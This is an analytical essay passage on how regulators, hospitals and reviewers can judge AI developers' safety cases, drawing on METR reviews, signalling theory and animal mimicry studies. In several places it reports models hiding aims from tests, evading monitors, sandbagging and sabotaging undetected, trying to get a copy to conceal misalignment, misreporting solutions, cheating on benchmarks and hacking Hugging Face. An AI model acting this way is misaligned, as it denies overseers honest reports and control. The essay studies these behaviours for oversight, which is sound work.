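A stricter check is to plant flaws and see whether reviewers find them. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with 133 published AI papers. They made 391 versions with a flaw in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results, and 540 with harmless changes, such as different spelling, and gave them all to a dozen automatic reviewers. None responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless changes. A simulated reviewer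 that always mentioned the flaw did stand out, so the method could have detected a difference. The experiment used research papers rather than safety cases, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested, such as GPT-4.1. But a regulator could still test its own reviewers, human or AI, by planting flaws in old safety cases.

Some flaws don't appear in the safety case itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a contest in which researchers trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then asked several teams to find out what was wrong. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

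### What outside reviewers saw

Anthropic has given outside reviewers more information than it published. METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in October 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote another, on Opus 4.6. It listed eight ways the model might cause a catastrophe by sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and gave four general reasons for thinking the risk very low. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions.

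METR agreed with the conclusion but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind three of the four general claims. It was uncertain about one of them, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests, because the model might have recognised the tests and METR knew of minor misbehaviour the tests had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence, but it doesn't prove the model is safe, just as thirty years of successful flights didn't prove the Nimrod was.

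Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections. In one answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could complete hidden side tasks had methodological faults, and that the model was probably worse at these tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

After seeing METR's draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR still recommends its review of the original version. This seems right, because the original shows what Anthropic would have relied on without outside help. A developer can improve a weak safety case by fixing each sentence a reviewer objects to, without changing the model.

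The sharpest disagreement was over a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company relied mainly on their opinions to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, because most of its tests of whether a model could work on its own had become too easy to rule anything out. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question.

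The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the risk was very low. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, but accepted it anyway because its own tests supported it and nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research.

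Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both reviews. A company with that power could allow only favourable reviews to appear. In this case, Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. In future, METR wants the company to be able to remove sensitive details but not to block publication.

The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had much less information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes their review, which relied mainly on the published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to do severe harm. Six people spent about four person-months on it. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model, or whether the "internal deployment"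 it covered meant DeepMind alone or all of Google. The case also didn't define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident.

The reviewers also challenged the premise in DeepMind's safety case that people under ordinary supervision can't do severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and releasing it took no stealth. Their other example is weaker, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost just over $460 million after a programming error in 2012, less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and deliberate harm by an AI model might attract more suspicion, but the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a case clear enough to criticise.

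A reader without inside access can't easily tell when a report's claims go beyond its evidence. In April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication. Testers had attacked one key component of the model's monitoring system, not the full system. Anthropic had found the error itself.

Outside review isn't yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the 186-page report of August 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't. METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Having METR write the assessment makes it harder for a developer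 to leave out an awkward danger, although METR still depends on what the companies let it see.

### Can tests carry the argument?

Better reviews won't help if the evidence can't support the top claim, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that it often can't. They say safety cases tend to rest on the premises that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't do harm with it, and that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does.

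One objection to the first premise is that no one has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full abilities. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A safety case based on the first result would have been badly wrong, even if everyone involved was honest. The objection to the second premise is that a single advance might produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together, or the gap between them might be shorter than the time between tests.

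Barnett and Thiergart think criminals are an easier problem than misaligned models. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than the criminals at finding what a model can do, and a developer can give them advantages such as a version without safety training. Their objection therefore least threatens safety cases like the small one above, provided nobody steals the model. A misaligned model, though, might use abilities that no tester had brought out. It might also behave well only in tests, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method, even in theory, that would establish what it would do in new situations.

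Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) thought developers could already make reasonable arguments that a model was unable to do harm, and that these were a good way to start. But they expected models to gain dangerous abilities, and developers would then have to argue that those abilities wouldn't lead to unacceptable harm. That has now happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous, so it couldn't have argued that the model was unable to do harm.

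METR disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart about how soon tests will stop being able to put an upper limit on models' abilities. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR said that tests could still do this for current models, and criticised Anthropic for using a survey instead. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, which suggests that setting an upper limit is getting harder.

The two sides also agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify their assumptions as part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues, who come partly from conventional safety engineering, don't think behavioural tests alone could justify such a high-stakes decision. They would also ask for evidence about how the company works, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. The two sides still disagree about whether any available evidence would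 be enough for a very capable model that might be misaligned. Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger position here, because nobody has yet produced evidence that would be enough.

### Listing the reasons an argument might fail

Engineers call anything that would weaken or overturn a safety case a *defeater*. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, all of which apply to the hospital example. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as news that an untrained criminal has already used the model to break into a clinic. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the model failed the tasks on purpose. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, failing 50 programming tasks doesn't show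 that the model is harmless if criminals can get in by tricking staff.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) made a systematic search for defeaters part of writing a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) would treat a case as incomplete until its authors had refuted each potential defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. This rule would have been useful for the Nimrod, because people required to look for reasons the aircraft might be unsafe would have been unlikely to start by assuming it was safe.

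The rule also gives developers a reason to list fewer defeaters, because each one creates work. Developers of unsafe systems have the most to gain from this, since they can't refute the true ones. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" in *Defeater Cards* (2026). A company can omit serious doubts, misclassify them, or add many trivial ones with neat answers so that the case appears to have survived a hard examination. AI models can produce a list of trivial defeaters and answers in minutes.

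Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for each defeater, recording who found it and how, how serious it is, why it was accepted or dismissed, and what risk remains. They based the form's sixteen requirements on 46 earlier works. Filling it in exposes lazy entries, some of which amount to "unless it doesn't work". But a developer can complete the form perfectly for the defeaters it chooses to mention and leave out the rest, and the researchers accept that developers could still game the form. They suggest third-party assessment, among other measures.

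Outsiders can check for missing defeaters by making their own list before they see the developer's. Suppose the developer lists 40 defeaters and the outsiders list 30, with 24 on both lists. If the developer has found 80% of all defeaters, as it has of the outsiders' list, there are about 50 in total and it has missed about 10. If only 12 match, the same reasoning gives a total of about 100. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

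Bloomfield tried this with lists from ChatGPT and Gemini for a real engineering project. Each list had about 40 defeaters, and the overlap between them suggested a total of around 70, though he calls the exercise speculative. Neither list included the defeater he considered most important, although both included its general type. AI models trained on similar text are likely to miss the same things, which makes their lists overlap too much and the estimated total too low. A developer and a reviewer who used the same AI model might agree on nearly everything and both overlook the same danger. Counting also gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, so reviewers still have to look at which ones are missing.

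Honest developers miss defeaters too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had missed in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders with only the published safety case could have listed "the classifiers might not be working" as a defeater, but they would have needed access to Anthropic's systems to confirm it.

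## How sceptical a receiver should be

Few receivers will ever have that kind of access to a developer's systems, so they have to decide how much weight to give claims they can't check and which claims are worth checking. Scepticism here means a policy for making those two decisions.

The weight of a marker is the number by which it multiplies the odds that a system is safe. In the regulator's example, the test passed 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones, so a pass multiplied the odds by 95/5, or 19. If 90% of unsafe systems passed instead, the multiplier would be only about 1.06. A receiver discounts a marker by using a smaller multiplier than the sender would like. A multiplier of 1 means ignoring the marker, and a multiplier below 1, which is sometimes right, means treating the marker as evidence that the system is unsafe.

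Scepticism differs from distrusting everything because a sceptic's judgement depends on the evidence. A sceptical hospital can tell a developer which result would change its mind, but developers have no reason to show evidence to a hospital that would distrust them whatever the result.

A receiver should also ask what else the sender could easily have shown. Suppose nearly all safe developers and half of unsafe ones pass a weak test, so a pass roughly doubles the odds that a developer is safe. Now suppose a much stronger test costs little more, and 80% of safe developers publish a pass on it, while no unsafe developer can. Only 20% of safe developers then show the weak result alone, compared with 50% of unsafe ones, so seeing only the weak result multiplies the odds of safety by 20/50, or 0.4. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) proves a related result about research.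 Many weak findings in favour of a hypothesis suggest that many people have looked into it, which makes the lack of a strong finding stronger evidence against it. It can therefore be sound reasoning to become less convinced after seeing weak supporting evidence, which psychologists had treated as a mistake.

### Birds that taste before they decide

Animals that can't rely on a marker often take a cautious sample. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, tested when wild birds do this. They put out 4,800 mealworms in twelve parks, half in Nanning in southern China and half in Kyoto. In each park, the mealworms on squares of one colour were always edible. Those on squares of another colour were either bitter with quinine (the originals) or harmless (the imitators). The share of imitators ranged from 0 to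 100% across the parks in each city.

The researchers counted a mealworm as tasted and rejected if a bird attacked it and left part of it. In both cities, this happened most often where imitators made up 40% or 60% of the mixed mealworms, and less often where they were rare or very common. The birds were warier of the mixed mealworms than of those with the reliable colour. In Nanning they tasted and rejected about 11% of the mixed mealworms and 1% of the reliable ones, compared with 14% and 5.5% in Kyoto.

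The peak is less clear when rejections are measured as a share of the mealworms birds attacked. The peak still appears in Kyoto, but in Nanning that share fell as bitter mealworms became rarer, as it would if birds tasted whatever they attacked and left the bitter ones. Each city had only one park for each ratio, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between parks.

Fish also seem to learn to avoid bad-tasting prey by sampling it more and more cautiously, rather than by its colour (Kaczmarski, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2023, *Increasingly cautious sampling, not the black colouration of unpalatable prey, is used*).

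He and colleagues had predicted a peak near 50%, because a bird is least able to guess how the next mealworm will taste at that point. Someone with more to lose should start checking long before the chances reach 50%.

### What an inspection is worth

Let p be the share of passing systems that are unsafe. As before, b is the benefit of relying on a safe system and h is the harm from relying on an unsafe one. A perfect inspection would let the receiver rely on every safe system and no unsafe one, which is worth (1 − p)b.

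If the receiver would otherwise have accepted, the inspection saves it the expected harm, ph. If it would have refused, the inspection gains it the benefit it was giving up, (1 − p)b. A receiver that follows the acceptance rule accepts when ph is the smaller of the two and refuses when it is the larger, so the value of a perfect inspection is

V = min(ph, (1 − p)b).

With a harm of 50 and a benefit of 1, as before:

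| Passing systems that are unsafe | Best choice without inspection | Value of a perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Accept | 0.05 |
| 0.6% | Accept | 0.29 |
| 2% | Nearly a toss-up | 0.98 |
| 9.5% | Refuse | 0.90 |
| 50% | Refuse | 0.50 |

The second and fourth rows show the regulator's test when 5% and 90% of unsafe systems pass, respectively. Inspection is worth about three times as much when 90% pass. It is most valuable when the receiver is undecided, which at these stakes happens when there is one unsafe system for every 50 safe ones. For a bird inspecting mealworms, the same formula puts the peak at 50% only if eating a bitter one is about as bad for the bird as eating a plain one is good.

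If an inspection costs 0.5, the receiver should buy one when between 1% and 50% of passing systems are unsafe. Below 1% it should rely on the marker, and above 50% it should refuse the system without an inspection. If an inspection costs more than 0.98, the receiver should never buy one.

Real inspections miss some unsafe systems. Suppose an inspection catches 80% of them and never rejects a safe one. If 0.6% of the systems that pass the test are unsafe, the inspection is worth 0.23, a little less than a perfect one. If 9.5% are unsafe, it is worth nothing, because 18 of the 90 unsafe systems that passed the test would also pass the inspection, alongside 855 safe ones. The unsafe share would still be just above the limit of one in 50, so the regulator would have to refuse them all anyway. A mediocre inspection is most useful when the test is already fairly good.

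The formula also leaves out deterrence. Suppose being believed is worth 100 to an unsafe developer and showing the marker costs it 80. If the receiver randomly inspects more than one in five of the systems that show the marker, the developer can expect to lose by showing it. But once unsafe developers stop showing the marker, the receiver will find nothing and be tempted to stop inspecting. It has to commit to inspecting even when it expects every system to pass.

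### Deciding in a hurry

Inspection takes time as well as money. More accurate decisions usually take longer, which biologists call a *speed–accuracy trade-off*. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) suggests that a hurried predator might avoid everything that looks roughly like a wasp. In its hypothetical example, a predator is offered bitter red prey, edible orange-red prey and edible blue prey. If it has no time to tell red from orange-red, it should eat only the blue, which halves its intake but never poisons it. At the time, nobody had measured this trade-off in birds, but bees do show it. *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics Under Different Levels of Predation* (Wang, Chittka and Ings, 2018) found that individual bumblebees differ in how careful they are but adjust to the level of danger.

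Doubt can slow an animal down. *Under pressure*, a review of high-stakes decisions, describes hoverflies that feed on flowers where crab spiders may be hiding. A fly that can't see the spider darts back and forth in front of the flower and feeds far less efficiently than one that can see where the danger is.

AI models go out of date quickly, so delay reduces their benefit. If a model will be useful for a year and an inspection takes three months, the receiver loses a quarter of the benefit of each safe model. At 0.6%, the loss is about 0.25, nearly all of the 0.29 that the inspection was worth. At 9.5%, the inspection is still worth 0.68 after the delay, because the receiver would otherwise refuse the model.

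### When a clean record is bad news

Under ancient Jewish law, if every judge on a court of 23 voted to condemn a defendant, the court had to acquit. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a rule can make sense.

Their main example is a police line-up. Based on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, perhaps because nobody else in it matches the description, and that 90% of witnesses then pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks after five witnesses have agreed, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. If 1% of line-ups are badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt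 to 95%.

In a fair line-up, ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times. So when all ten agree, there is a serious chance that the line-up was badly run, in which case their agreement is not evidence of guilt. A perfect record is suspicious for this reason only if a genuine one would usually have some flaws.

AI models usually have some faults. In June, METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly overt faults, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought this especially plausible because OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

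Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing a dangerous aim, and an evaluator examines its behaviour in 1,000 tasks. Ordinary models sometimes misbehave even though they are concealing nothing.

| Concealing models with a clean record | Misbehaviour by an ordinary model | Chance of concealment after a clean record | Chance of concealment after visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 in 1,000 tasks | 67% | 1% |
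| 90% | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 3 in 1,000 tasks | 2% | 10% |

In the first row, an ordinary model completes 1,000 tasks without a fault only about 5% of the time, so a clean record probably comes from a model that is hiding something. In the second, better training has made ordinary models almost faultless, so a clean record barely helps the evaluator distinguish them from models that are hiding something. In the third, concealment nearly always fails, so a clean record is evidence that the model is not hiding anything.

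METR's inference therefore assumes that dangerous models can hide their faults and that developers haven't found a way to remove most faults from ordinary models. The reassuring half of the inference also assumes that monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour would catch careful misbehaviour too. This is the weakest assumption, because a model might cheat openly at programming tasks, where little is at stake, and still hide something more serious.

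OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, provided a test of the idea within three months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

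The number of flags is the number of bad acts multiplied by the share that monitors catch. If Sol misbehaved 200 times and monitors caught 90%, there would be 180 flags. If Astra had half as many, 90, that could mean 100 bad acts with the same monitoring, or 200 with monitoring half as good. OpenAI says its evaluations as a whole show Astra breaking security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and it observed the evasion mostly when it had asked the model to evade. A real improvement seems the more likely explanation for most of the drop, but a halving is weaker evidence of improvement when the monitoring has also got worse.

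A clean record can also make its reader less careful. On an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, against about 30% for the next best model. It seemed so honest that peralice at first blamed the grading software for the few cases marked as cheating. A closer look showed that the software was right, because the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered.

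### Can any record count in a developer's favour?

A developer could fairly complain that, by this reasoning, no test record could support a claim of safety, because faults show that a model is misaligned and the absence of faults shows that it is hiding something.

The complaint is right about a receiver who becomes more worried whatever happens. Such a receiver is making an error in arithmetic. The chance of concealment before the test has to equal the average of the chances afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first row of the table, a clean record comes up 13.5% of the time and raises the chance to 67%, so a record with faults has to lower it, and does, to 1%. METR's position passes this check, since it treated Sol's visible faults as reassuring about concealment. (Visible faults can still be a reason not to use a model, because an openly reckless one may do plenty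 of harm.)

The complaint has more force if the receiver never specifies what would settle the matter. METR did specify this, though its standard is demanding. It says that checking whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. A clean record can count in a developer's favour again only if the developer is able and willing to grant that access.

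If receivers come to prefer slightly flawed records, unsafe developers can supply them with almost no effort by leaving in a few harmless faults and reporting them frankly. Receivers should therefore base their suspicion on what they know about monitoring and training, and not trust a record more because it has flaws.

### What too much doubt costs

Excessive doubt does harm partly by changing which developers provide evidence. In the earlier example of a safety case without outside tests, an honest case cost 26, a fake one cost 14, and being fully believed was worth 100. If receivers became wary and gave such cases only a fifth of their former credit, a developer would lose 6 by publishing an honest case but still gain 6 by publishing a fake. Honest developers would stop publishing and imitators would continue, so the remaining cases would deserve even less credit than the sceptics gave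 them. Some honest developers would still do the analysis for their own use, but they might not publish it.

Twenty rounds of hostile testing cost a safe developer 40 and an unsafe one 100. If receivers halve the credit they give this marker, safe developers will still want it and unsafe ones will have even less reason to seek it. A moderate discount therefore does little harm when a marker is hard to fake, but when it is easy to fake, the discount can leave only unsafe developers producing it. Receivers do better to inspect easily faked evidence or ignore it than to give it partial credit.

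A receiver that refuses too much also stops learning. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* (McLean and Herberstein, 2021) tested four explanations for why poor imitations of ants survive and found support for only one, that predators lack the information to tell the imitations from real ants. Predators have to decide what to eat while they are still learning, so some may never find out which of the prey they avoid are harmless. Similarly, a hospital that turns down every new developer's model never finds out how many of those models were safe.

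### True warnings that look like tactics

The doubtful claims discussed so far have been reassuring, but developers also publish warnings. A developer that warns that a new kind of model is dangerous may gain if other developers slow down in response, just as a bird may gain by giving a false hawk alarm.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) works out the consequences for two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The first result is what the paper calls a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past, so it tends to persist after conditions change. Because each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, it requires too high a level of risk before it will act. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring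 about joint action.

The second result is that a laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more serious, can destroy its rival's trust in any evidence it shares. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

A calculation separate from the paper's model shows how much detecting false alarms can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has found a real danger. It always warns its rival if it has, and still does so half of the time if it has found nothing. A rival that hears a warning should put the chance of real danger at about 18%. If pausing is worthwhile only above 25%, the rival will ignore every warning, including the true ones. If the rival can detect nine out of ten false alarms, however, a warning that passes its check is true about 69% of the time, and the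 rival should pause.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gave grounds for this suspicion in September, pointing out that laboratories had warned for years of extreme danger while their business grew enormously. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a different reason for carrying on: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". His objection to pausing would stand even if he believed every warning. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers had the same fear of losing the lead.

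*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this second view. It models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, and finds that even a real but limited disaster would probably not slow the players down, because it wouldn't change what they stand to win. A disaster might even speed them up if they rate their own chances above their rivals'. Only a change in the payoffs, such as legal liability for harm, would slow them down.

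The two papers disagree about how much it would help to have better evidence. Letting rivals check the evidence should help if they are reluctant to stop because they suspect a trick, but it won't be enough if they are reluctant because stopping means losing. Bessent's remark suggests that the incentive to keep going is at least a large part of the problem between countries.

Checking matters under either view, because nobody will slow down without a way to see whether others have. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms agree to develop at a safe pace, and a firm that breaks the agreement gains a lead until its rival finds out. The lead equals the time to detection multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and cheating takes six months to detect, the cheating firm gets three months ahead and stays there. If detection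 takes one month, the lead is only about two weeks, and cheating is much less tempting.

### Who can afford to look

At 0.6%, a perfect inspection is worth 0.29 to a hospital. If it costs 20, no hospital will pay for one alone, but 69 hospitals that split the cost would each gain slightly more than they paid. Each would still prefer the other 68 to pay. This is the usual argument for a regulator, or for an outside evaluator that somebody funds on everyone's behalf.

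Rival developers have the skill and the computers to inspect one another, and in the early-warning model they are the ones who need to, but they are also the inspectors a developer least wants to admit. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory.

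Most receivers will therefore rely on somebody else's judgement, and they need to know what it was based on. METR warns that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic again had a veto, though it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced a policy of giving independent evaluators more access. A hospital that reads both the report and the review still gets nearly all its facts from Anthropic.

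The problem grows when receivers copy each other. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and each hospital's own check is right 80% of the time. Hospitals decide in turn and can see earlier decisions but not the checks behind them. If the first two approve a system, a third whose own check was unfavourable should still approve, because two favourable checks outweigh its one unfavourable check. The same reasoning applies to every later hospital. An unsafe system has a 4% chance of getting past the first two, after which a hundred hospitals may approve it based on only two checks.

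A hundred approvals look like overwhelming evidence to anyone who counts them as separate judgements. If each hospital published the result of its own check along with its decision, later ones could add up the results, and bad results for an unsafe system would soon outnumber good ones. For this to work, hospitals would also have to keep running their checks, which is hard to justify to a finance department when a hundred others have already approved the system.

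## Evidence that unsafe developers and models cannot easily produce

If a hundred hospitals rely on two checks, it matters a great deal how hard those checks are to fool. Spence's test for diplomas applies to each proposed remedy, and it asks how much harder the evidence is for an unsafe developer or model to produce than for a safe one. An unsafe developer will look for the easiest way to produce that evidence, which often means bypassing a check instead of passing it.

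### Tests the developer has not seen

A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model on the answers. When Singh and colleagues trained a model heavily on data from Chatbot Arena, its success rate on similar requests roughly doubled. Keeping the questions secret prevents this and puts a safe developer at almost no disadvantage, since its model should do about as well on new questions as on old ones.

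*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows why even a little private knowledge helps a judge who is questioning others. In its basic model, one speaker knows the answer to a question and another knows nothing. The judge has only a rough idea of the answer and has to pick the expert. In the outcome that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth, and the other speaker gives each answer as often as an expert would.

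Suppose the answer is a number between −1 and 1. If the judge's own estimate is always within 0.1 of the truth, a bluff will be consistent with that estimate about 10% of the time. If the estimate is only within 0.5, the chance rises to 42%, but bluffs on five unrelated questions would all be consistent with the judge's estimates only about 1% of the time.

This result applies better to developers that don't know their model's failure rate than to developers that hide it. An unsafe developer that knows its model fails 4% of the time can report 2%, and a rough estimate won't expose a lie that small.

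Test questions also stop being secret when an evaluator tests a model over the developer's ordinary connection, because the developer receives every question and can save them for training the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies promise not to view, keep or train on such material without permission. It also suggests planting distinctive "canary" data in a test, which can later reveal that a model has trained on it. An unsafe developer could easily make the promise too, so the canaries matter more, although a developer could remove some of them by rewording the questions.

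A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test can pass a secret test as easily as a public one, because it doesn't need to have seen the questions.

### Looking inside the company

Training a model produces logs, data, staff messages and records of computer use, so an honest developer already has this evidence. A developer that wanted to disguise what it had done would have to fabricate a second set with no contradictions. For an honest developer, the main drawback of sharing these records is the risk of leaks. It can reduce that risk by having auditors work on its premises or on monitored computers, much as companies do when they examine each other's secrets before a merger.

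The best evidence that such access helps is the contest mentioned earlier, in which the team that couldn't see a model's training data failed to find the model's hidden aim. That was only one contest, with a model built for the purpose, but it directly tested whether access helps auditors find a hidden aim.

Evaluators of commercial models usually get less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR online access to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw written reasoning. It also supplied a guide to its software and updated answers to a questionnaire. The list of what OpenAI provided didn't include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its training data.

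An unsafe developer rarely has to forge records, because it can choose which ones to show. Brundage and colleagues warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an audit's findings are correct for the systems examined but wrong for the company as a whole. A developer may have research versions, models customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose it has 40 systems and two are dangerous. If the developer picks ten for the audit, it can leave out both. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one dangerous system is 44%, and with twenty it is 76%.

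Random selection works only if the list of 40 is complete. Auditors could check that by *compute accounting*, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power and looking for undisclosed training. Brundage and colleagues say this is technically difficult, so less thorough audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

### Proving which model was tested

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. Cryptography can make this much harder. A program reduces the model's weights to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number, and some chips can sign a statement of which weights and software they are running. An auditor can compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use. This takes an honest developer some engineering work, but a dishonest one would have to defeat the cryptography or tamper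 with the chip. The fingerprint is close to being an index, meaning a signal that can't be faked, but it only establishes the model's identity, so it doesn't help if the tested model was dangerous and fooled the test.

Similar chips can also keep test questions secret. A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The evaluator loads the questions and the developer loads the model, without either seeing what the other supplied. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this with Anthropic and AISI, using OpenMined's PySyft software on Nvidia H100 chips. So far it has covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. The trial suggests that the basic method can work, but it is weak evidence about what the method would cost for a leading model that runs on many chips.

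The easiest way to get around the fingerprint is to leave the weights alone and change the software around them. A product's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and tools, and on which of several models handles each request. A developer could loosen a filter the day after the test without changing the fingerprint. Extending the fingerprint to all the surrounding software would catch this, but then every routine update would also change the fingerprint, and somebody would have to decide which changes mattered.

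### Incidents in real use

A good record after release is harder to fake than a good test result, because customers and victims hold part of the evidence. A safe developer earns a good record by running its business normally, while an unsafe developer has to keep people from noticing or reporting incidents.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when people would report a larger share of incidents. If a model completes a million tasks without a reported incident, and people would have reported any that occurred, its true incident rate is probably below 3 in a million. If people report only one incident in ten, the limit is about 30 in a million.

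In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which includes incident reporting rules, didn't apply. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill, in part by counting some kinds of incident only if they actually caused harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

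*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. The request is only modest evidence that OpenAI's views had changed, because its reputation had already suffered and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

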